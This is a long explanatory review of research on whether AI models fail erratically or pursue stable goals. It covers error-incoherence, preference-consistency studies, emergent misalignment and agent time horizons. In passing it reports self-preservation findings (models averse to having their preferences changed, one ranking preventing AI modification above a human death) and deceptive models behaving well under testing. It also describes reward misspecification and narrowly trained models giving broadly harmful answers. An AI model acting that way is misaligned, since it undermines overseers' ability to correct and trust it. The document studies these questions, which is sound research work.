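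On SWE-bench, the models' error-incoherence rose on longer tasks even though its highest possible value fell. The researchers scored each attempt by which of a task's unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) it passed. When every test is pass or fail, the error-incoherence of a set of tests can't be higher than its average pass rate, and the models failed more tests on longer tasks.

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more varied. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can justify more of them. In that case, the pattern comes from the questions,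 not from the models.

Length could also be a symptom of confusion, since an attempt that goes wrong early may go on for longer and reach almost any answer. The experiments with reasoning budgets support this possibility, because the researchers chose how much reasoning to allow. They set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high, and gave Sonnet 4 between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of words). With larger budgets the models became more accurate, and all except Sonnet 4 became slightly less error-incoherent. So letting a model think for longer doesn't seem to make it erratic. But if the port system takes twice as long as usual over a routine decision, its owners have a good reason to check the result.

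The port's owners could also ask the AI the same question several times, though they would have to compare the answers before any ship sailed. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. If a system starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging 30 answers reduces the variance to 0.01, and error-incoherence falls from 0.75 to 0.09. Nearly all of the remaining error is systematic, which more averaging won't remove.

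### The mixed evidence on model size

The link between error-incoherence and model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models 5,700 MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and on the easiest questions their errors were also more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

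A rising score doesn't mean that a larger model behaves more erratically overall. Suppose that squared bias and variance both start at 0.5, and that each increase in size halves the squared bias and cuts the variance by a quarter:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Medium model | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
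| Large model | 0.125 | 0.281 | 0.406 | 0.69 |

The large model's answers vary less than the small model's. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen even faster.

On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family but not in Meta's Llama 3 family. RobertM notes in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

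The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The function had four dimensions and curved fifty times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the lowest point harder to reach. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict the next step from the current position, using 20,000 training paths of 4,096 steps each. They then took 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points.

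As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This bears on the disagreement about whether capable agents will pursue the wrong goal consistently or the right goal badly.

RobertM objects that the smallest models went wrong because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different goal. This is a serious problem because every path in the training data led towards the same point, so the models had no rival goal to learn. The variance in this experiment also measures the spread between paths from different starting points, rather than between repeated attempts at one task, because the models always chose the most likely next digit, which removes chance from their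 predictions.

In his reply, Sohl-Dickstein counted three settings that compare intelligence with error-incoherence, and said that two of them, the imitation optimisers and his 2023 survey of opinions, show a robust positive link. Results are mixed in the third, which is the only one that measured repeated attempts by language models. RobertM therefore seems right that the experiments don't establish that larger models make more erratic errors. The experiments do support the weaker claim that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors more systematic.

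Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from a project that tests the reliability of AI agents, reports that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The project attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. But its measures of consistency cover the order of an agent's actions and the computing effort it uses, as well as whether it succeeds. A larger model might score lower just because it can fix a bug in three good ways and doesn't always use the same one.

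### Erratic errors and dangerous goals

RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio and provides little evidence about whether a model pursues goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, even though it rarely makes mistakes. RobertM asks why anyone should conclude from that score that the model won't steadily pursue a goal that harms people.

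Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. This is reassuring only if the tests cover the situations in which the model would do harm. RobertM worries about a deceptive model that behaves well while people are measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein counts deception as bias, because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but a test in which it behaves perfectly adds nothing to its bias or variance.

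The score also doesn't measure whether the errors within a single run are consistent with one another. Suppose the port's owners simulate ten years of operations thirty times. In each simulation, the system picks a different shipping line and spends the ten years driving that line's competitors out of business. The system's error-incoherence would be high because the outcome changes from run to run, but every run would contain a coherent and harmful plan. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers accepted that they hadn't studied consistency within a run, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

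A low score isn't good evidence of a goal either. RobertM gave the example of a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed that its errors would count as perfectly coherent. The same is true of a model that has learned a false fact and repeats it. Bias shows that something steady is causing the errors, but finding out whether that cause is a goal requires looking inside the model or testing it in new situations.

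Some variation is also useful. A commenter who uses language models for creative writing would have little use for one that always wrote the same thing. This doesn't affect the results for GPQA and MMLU, where every question has one right answer, but it would matter when applying the measure to open-ended work.

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in much of the paper and revised the accompanying blog post. They had originally written in the post that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". In the new version, they describe the link with length as their "most robust finding" and the link with intelligence as "inconsistent". They also added a warning that their method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said they had put together much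 more hastily than the paper.

The paper still concludes more than its experiments justify. It predicts that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not come from pursuing any stable goal. Most of the experiments compared a model's answers with a known right answer, so they were unlikely to reveal a stable goal of the model's own. Sohl-Dickstein defends the prediction by arguing that trends in simple systems have often continued in much more powerful ones, and he trusts measurements of this kind more than thought experiments. But the trend here differs between families of models and between easy and hard questions, which makes it a poor basis for the prediction.

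### When training rewards the wrong thing

Hägele and colleagues make an important exception to their own prediction. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = (behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

The part in the first bracket shrinks as a model gets better at what its training rewards, but the part in the second bracket doesn't, because it arises when developers fail to reward what they wanted.

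Suppose the port's owners want ships to wait 10 hours on average, but they train the system to improve a dashboard figure that leaves out ships waiting outside the harbour. A system that did perfectly by the dashboard would keep ships waiting for 14 hours. An early version of the system averages 16 hours with a variance of 36, and a later, more capable version averages 14 hours with a variance of 1:

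| | Bias from behaviour | Bias from the dashboard | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 0.5 |
| Later version | 0 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

The later version performs much better, but nearly all of its remaining error is systematic. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no meaningful fault of this kind, because the tasks came with answer keys and unit tests. They worry that if developers specify the objective badly, this part of the bias would come to dominate as models become more capable.

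This exception may cover much of the work that people most want to give to capable agents. Nobody can specify exactly what it means to run a port, a company or a research programme well, so developers have to train on substitutes such as dashboard figures and customer ratings. The experiments give some reason to expect erratic failures in tasks whose goals people can specify exactly. By the researchers' own account, greater capability may make failures in other tasks more consistent.

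### Newer models that repeat their mistakes

The models in these experiments were among the most capable in the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Several later studies ran newer models repeatedly on the same tasks but measured consistency differently, so they are not direct replications.

The closest comparison is *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. On almost every task, a model either succeeded all five times or failed all five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five fixes were wrong. These tasks accounted for 68 per cent of its failed runs. The share was 80 per cent for Llama 4 and 40 per cent for Claude. Gemini's was 16 per cent, partly because it often submitted nothing when it failed.

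GPT-5's wrong fixes for the same task also resembled one another. Their similarity in meaning averaged 0.85, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.53 for fixes to unrelated tasks. Mehta concludes that the model was misreading the problem in the same way each time. Asking it to explain the bug before editing any code raised its success rate only from 44.4 to 46 per cent.

We can estimate GPT-5's error-incoherence from these figures by counting each task as passed or failed. The 19 tasks that it always failed add a lot of error and no variance. Even if its other failures were spread across the remaining 31 tasks to give the most variance possible, its error-incoherence would be only about 0.27 after correcting for the small number of runs, so at least about 73 per cent of its error was systematic. Hägele and colleagues counted unit tests rather than whole tasks, so their scores aren't directly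 comparable, but this result is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that capable models fail erratically.

It is easier to reconcile with their finding about length. Mehta found that runs tended to be shorter on tasks where a model always submitted a wrong fix, as if the model had settled early on a mistaken reading. The correlation was weak, at −0.26, and may partly reflect differences between the models, because GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per run to Gemini's 78.5 and had many more of these repeated failures.

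*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, also found that errors tend to recur. It asked each question twice, with different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and at least 3 for every model. The researchers conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

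That conclusion doesn't follow, because guessing can also produce high ratios when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 900 easy questions right and tosses a coin on 100 hard ones. It gets 50 of the hard questions wrong the first time, and 50 per cent of those wrong again. Of the 950 questions it got right the first time, it gets 25 wrong the second time, or 2.6 per cent. The ratio of these two error rates is 19, though every error came from a coin toss. To tell a false belief from a guess, the researchers would need to check whether the model gives the same wrong answer both times, as Mehta did by comparing the fixes.

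How often an error recurs also depends on the kind of error. *CausalDS* (2026) ran data-analysis agents three times on each task. When an agent made a data science mistake in at least one run, it made one in all three runs 51.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 35.6 per cent for reasoning mistakes and 8.3 per cent for trouble with tools or running code. If an agent had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing each run, the figure would be about 14 per cent. This supports the complaint in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that a single score combines errors with different causes. An agent's error-incoherence could rise just because its developers had corrected its misunderstandings of statistics but not its trouble with tools.

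Similarly, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 8,000 runs by four models and found that consistent behaviour usually went with right answers. On some hard questions, however, the agents kept committing confidently to a wrong answer.

Erratic failure may be most common near the limit of what a model can do. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared tasks that agents always completed, always failed or only sometimes completed. The agents' choice of tools varied most on the tasks they only sometimes completed, where they also tended to drift gradually away from the methods that worked. As models improve, they should become reliable at these tasks, and people will then give them harder ones. Erratic errors could therefore remain common in difficult work even if they disappear from any particular task.

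However, difficulty doesn't always make agents less consistent. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that the most capable agents were about equally consistent in how they approached a task each time, whether it was easy, medium or hard. The paper also separates consistency within a task from consistency across tasks. An agent may do a task exactly the same way every time and still have no strategy that carries over to other tasks. If the port system unloaded the same ship in the same order thirty times and cleared the same customs queue in the same way thirty times, its owners still wouldn't know whether the two habits served a single goal.

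## Testing whether language models have stable preferences

Researchers test whether a model's habits serve a single goal by offering it choices between many kinds of outcomes and checking whether one set of scores, called a utility function, explains all its choices. Economists test shoppers in much the same way. Developers don't give a language model a utility function, but if its choices fit one, the model at least behaves as if it were maximizing that function.

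In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model's answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the two outcomes in both orders.

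### Fitting scores to three outcomes

The researchers assumed that each outcome has an average score, μ, and that its score on any occasion varies around this average along a bell curve with variance σ². The model picks whichever outcome scores higher at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

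Suppose a model picks a car over a horse 84 per cent of the time and a horse over a kayak 69 per cent of the time. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1, and the choices imply that the car scores 1 higher than the horse, which scores 0.5 higher than the kayak. We can therefore score the kayak 0, the horse 0.5 and the car 1.5. These scores predict that the model will pick the car over the kayak 93 per cent of the time, which we can test by asking it to choose between the two.

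If the model picks the kayak over the car 70 per cent of the time, no scores will fit its choices. Whatever the variances, an outcome can win more than half the time only if its average score is higher. The averages would therefore have to form a circle, like the preferences in the money pump with fruit, which is impossible.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about some of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, fitted the scores to the answers, and used them to predict choices they had left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles like the one above were also rarer in these models, making up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest, compared with 25 per cent if every choice were a coin toss.

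This is evidence that the models have a single goal, at least across one list of outcomes. The scores predict new choices, which the utility function of Shah's twitching creature could not do. Cycles are also rare, which rules out the simplest kind of money pump.

Expected utility requires more than this, so the researchers also asked about lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They used each model's choices to calculate a score for the lottery, then compared it with the average of the scores for its two prizes. The two were closer in more capable models. This was also true when a model had to estimate the probabilities itself, for instance when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and its possible outcomes were victories by particular candidates.

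The scores became more alike as models became more capable, so they do not look like random draws from all possible goals. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this convergence to overlapping training data. More capable models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, as the bias towards goal preservation that Gallow describes would suggest. But they were also more averse to coercive power, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't grow with capability. These results come from answers to hypothetical questions, so they don't establish that any model would resist retraining or turn down power.

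### When a model has no preference

Some models tend to pick option A regardless of what it is. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed first. It chose the money in either order when the offer rose to $10,000, and the car in either order when the offer fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A indicates indifference, and they count such answers as an even split. Counting them this way made the fitted scores more accurate for many models.

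That improvement is weak evidence of indifference, because averaging over both orders would also remove a mere habit of picking the first option, which no score for cars or money could represent. The example also doesn't rule out one of Thornley's preferential gaps. GPT-4o would have such a gap if it kept picking the first option at both $2,500 and $4,000.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a scale with no neutral point, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison.

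They also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The researchers infer that a model largely constructs its preferences in response to the question, as Ariely's students seem to have done with prices.

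This weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a deep-seated ranking of nationalities, but it doesn't make forced choices meaningless. A person might also tick "no preference" and still treat two groups unequally. The port system also has to make forced choices, such as which ship to unload first when two arrive together and only one berth is free.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large contradictions in models' preference judgments that depended on how the researchers asked their questions. The paper notes that people also contradict themselves, so anyone who wants to replace human judges with a model should ask whether the model contradicts itself more than they do.

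### The same choice in a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them among software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task the model was doing when it faced the question. Five models made choices among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task.

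The rankings were broadly similar across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts, where 1 would mean the same order. However, about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

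Claude, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. This seems to conflict with *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which used some of a model's answers to predict others and found that predicting more capable models required less information about the setting. Both findings could be true if capable models respond to context in regular ways. A person who writes differently for a teacher and for Reddit may be quite predictable to someone who knows both audiences.

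Trhlik and colleagues didn't distinguish a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user wants to read. The difference may not matter much to the port's owners. If their system values safety highly in test questions but less when drafting a schedule for an impatient manager, the test was a poor predictor of its behavior, whichever change was responsible.

### One ranking or several

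Several consistent rankings can combine into a cycle, as the three company directors' votes did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that something similar happens inside language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values.

Researchers gave seven openly available models repeated choices within each of four categories: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a driverless car might hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete, so its preferences formed a cycle.

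Chawla and colleagues also applied a stricter rule to the data as a whole. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly every model broke this rule on nearly every task by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

The rule depends on all the scores being equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ. Suppose the car now scores 2 on average with a variance of 9, while the horse averages 1 and the kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.25. The horse beats the kayak 92 per cent of the time, but the car beats the kayak only 74 per cent of the time. This breaks the rule, even though the language model has a single ranking and only its score for the car is noisier. The test results are therefore stronger evidence against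 the simplest single-ranking models than against the one in *Utility Engineering*.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, as if the model picked one at random before each choice. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-back choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied with the subject. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, for the driverless-car dilemmas, but about three for jokes.

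A model can give conflicting rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked 50 US cities by population, it placed Denver 41st in its main ranking and third in two others. It probably had inconsistent information about Denver, and inconsistent information could also cause some of the disagreement in moral dilemmas.

### Do models act on their preferences?

In most of these tests, the model answers with only a letter or a number. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time. The as-if objective therefore also fits most of these models' open answers, but they still only had to state a choice, not act on it.

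*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that those scenarios were also hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The choices included long and short versions of the same chore, questions from Quora, and professional tasks.

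Models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them preferred questions inviting abstract reflection to questions from real people. The abstract questions resembled what the models wrote when given free time. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent" because training objectives don't easily explain them. But the models largely agreed on which questions they preferred, so these preferences were hardly arbitrary.

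On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when the researchers excluded six models that strongly favoured the first or second position. For the professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily have arisen by chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a trader could exploit the model, but less helpful for judging whether it has conflicting goals, since it may just not be comparing the options properly.

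A preference could also fail to motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the choices of each of seven models, and these rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of its ranking.

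Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the better reward 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but harmful causes did affect their work, since judges chose work done for a harmful cause over work with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time.

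An as-if objective can therefore predict what a model will choose without predicting how hard it will work, though the model may still act on its preferences in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more direct measure, based on how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. Ordinary test scores can't measure this, because a model may fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't fully use it. Suppose the port system finds 90 per cent of wrongly labelled containers when that is its only job, but 60 per cent when it is also scheduling the ships. While scheduling, it uses two-thirds of the skill it showed when finding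 containers was its only job.

The comparison is only as reliable as its list of skills. Keeping track of several jobs at once is also a skill, and a model that lacks it might fall short however firmly it pursues the goal. The measure comes closest to testing for freedom from self-defeat, because it captures success that a model could have achieved but didn't, but it doesn't show whether the model has a goal of its own.

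### A bad character or scattered failures?

Further training can change a model's behaviour far more than its developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training models on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, also led them to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the bad examples bring out a malicious persona that the model learned from human writing. In that case, an outsider who recognised the persona could predict much of what the model would do.

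The rate of bad answers depends on the training data, the questions and the number of attempts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 1.75 to 5.25 per cent of cases across six versions of a model trained on insecure code, and none from the original model. For four of the six versions, the margin of error included zero.

Rates were much higher in Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko's *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They trained six versions of the model Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad material. They asked each version 350 questions ten times and kept the most harmful answer to each question. By this count, the version trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to 65 per cent of the questions, and the other five to between 87 and 97 per cent.

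Keeping the worst of ten answers makes occasional failures look common. A model with an independent 10 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer each time would give at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to about 65 per cent of questions (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). With a 30 per cent chance, it would do so for about 97 per cent. Every version looked less harmful in a single run, so the harmful answers were not fully repeatable.

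Weckauff and colleagues also asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system fitted it better. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time.

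When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code version picked its own 97 per cent of the time if the answer was fairly harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time if it was very harmful. The version trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that any narrow training produces the same malicious character. Some versions behaved like a villain and described themselves that way, while others did harm but described themselves as well behaved, so asking a model about its goals would expose only the first kind.

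The failures follow a pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would produce worse answers afterwards. Some of the pattern therefore seems to come from what the model had already learned.

Research on emergent misalignment often reports "coherence" scores, but these measure something different from unity of goal, freedom from self-defeat or repeatability. The judge's instructions in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) ask only whether an answer makes sense as a reply to the question. A completely wrong or cruel answer can score 100. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives such scores for four models before and after training on code:

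| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o's answers still made sense after training on insecure code, as we would expect if it had adopted a new character. Qwen3's answers often didn't make sense after the same training, but training on secure code damaged the model at least as much. Narrow training can therefore make a model incoherent, so researchers who count its bad answers need to separate the incoherent ones from the malicious ones.

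If a model can take on different characters, the preferences in all these experiments may belong to the character rather than the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested this by looking inside two open models for a signal that predicts which tasks they choose. Strengthening the signal while a model was playing an evil character made it more evil. This suggests that the signal tracks whatever the current character favours rather than one fixed set of values. If the port's owners measured the preferences of their system's usual helpful character, they would know little about what the system would want after a prompt or further training brought out a different character.

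## How AI agents behave over long runs and in real use

An agent on a long task takes hundreds of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A model that answers test questions consistently might still drift from the task, ruin it with a random mistake, or keep pursuing a goal its developers didn't want.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures how long a task an agent can handle. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt the same ones. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it is expected to complete half the time.

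METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a time horizon isn't how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems also wouldn't make a thousand-hour task, because an agent could do each one separately. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

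In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people's times typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

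Long tasks require steady aims, so the trend is good evidence that agents are getting better at sticking to an assigned aim. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on horizons, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the earlier calculation of how much steadier a system becomes when it corrects its errors as it goes.

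### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. One reason this might be true, as Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains, is that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. The agent then resembles a radioactive atom, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. If h is the horizon and t is the length of the task:

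chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would finish half of its 27-hour tasks and a quarter of its 54-hour tasks. It would have an 80 per cent chance of finishing tasks 0.32 times as long as its horizon, or about 9 hours.

We would expect this pattern from an agent that stays on task but occasionally makes a mistake it can't recover from. An agent that drifted would be more likely to fail in the tenth hour than in the first, because its errors would build up.

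METR's 80 per cent horizons are shorter than Ord's rule predicts. For GPT-5, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, while the rule predicts 44 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and implies an 80 per cent horizon of just over one hour, while the rule predicts almost four.

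METR uses a different curve, with a steepness β that can vary between models:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

A low β means success falls slowly as tasks get longer, which puts the 80 per cent horizon far below the 50 per cent one. METR noticed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and that these few failures flatten the whole curve. To measure the effect, it recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better, because the steeper curve also dropped faster on long tasks.

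Hamilton (2026) calls these failures a "baseline noise floor of random error". They are the best sign of erratic behaviour in the time-horizon data, since an agent that can often complete ten-hour tasks has no obvious reason to fail five-minute ones. But some could be systematic, if a model fails the same easy task every time.

### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton also fitted a curve in which the chance of failing can change during a task:

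chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant, as Ord assumed. If k is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. It was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate. The difference is large for an agent with a 27-hour horizon:

| Value of k | 80% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on a 270-hour task |
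| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (constant risk) | 8.7 hours | 97% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 4.1 hours | 91% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 1.3 hours | 81% | 20% |

So a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability probably means about 4 hours at 80 per cent, or less if the newest models resemble Opus 4.6. A port would want at least 99 per cent reliability for most of its decisions, but horizons at such high standards are much harder to estimate. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet one gives a 99 per cent horizon a twentieth as long as the other's.

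A falling risk may not count against drift, because nobody watched the risk fall during a run. Hamilton inferred it by comparing tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same result even if the agent never became steadier. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It fails about 25 per cent of all its tasks in the first hour. In the sixth hour, it fails only about 2 per cent of the tasks still running, because nearly all of them are the easier kind.

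The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. A constant risk of failure per minute can't explain why difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

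METR reports that when GPT-5 repeated tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3 per cent of tasks, instead of about two-thirds.

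These figures imply that at most about a fifth of the error comes from variance (a share called error-incoherence), even after correcting for the small number of runs. Mehta's repeated tests of GPT-5 on software bugs gave similar results. Most of the model's failures near its limit are therefore consistent rather than random. They still may not come from a wrong goal, because a model that lacks a skill will also fail every time.

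### Tidy tasks and real jobs

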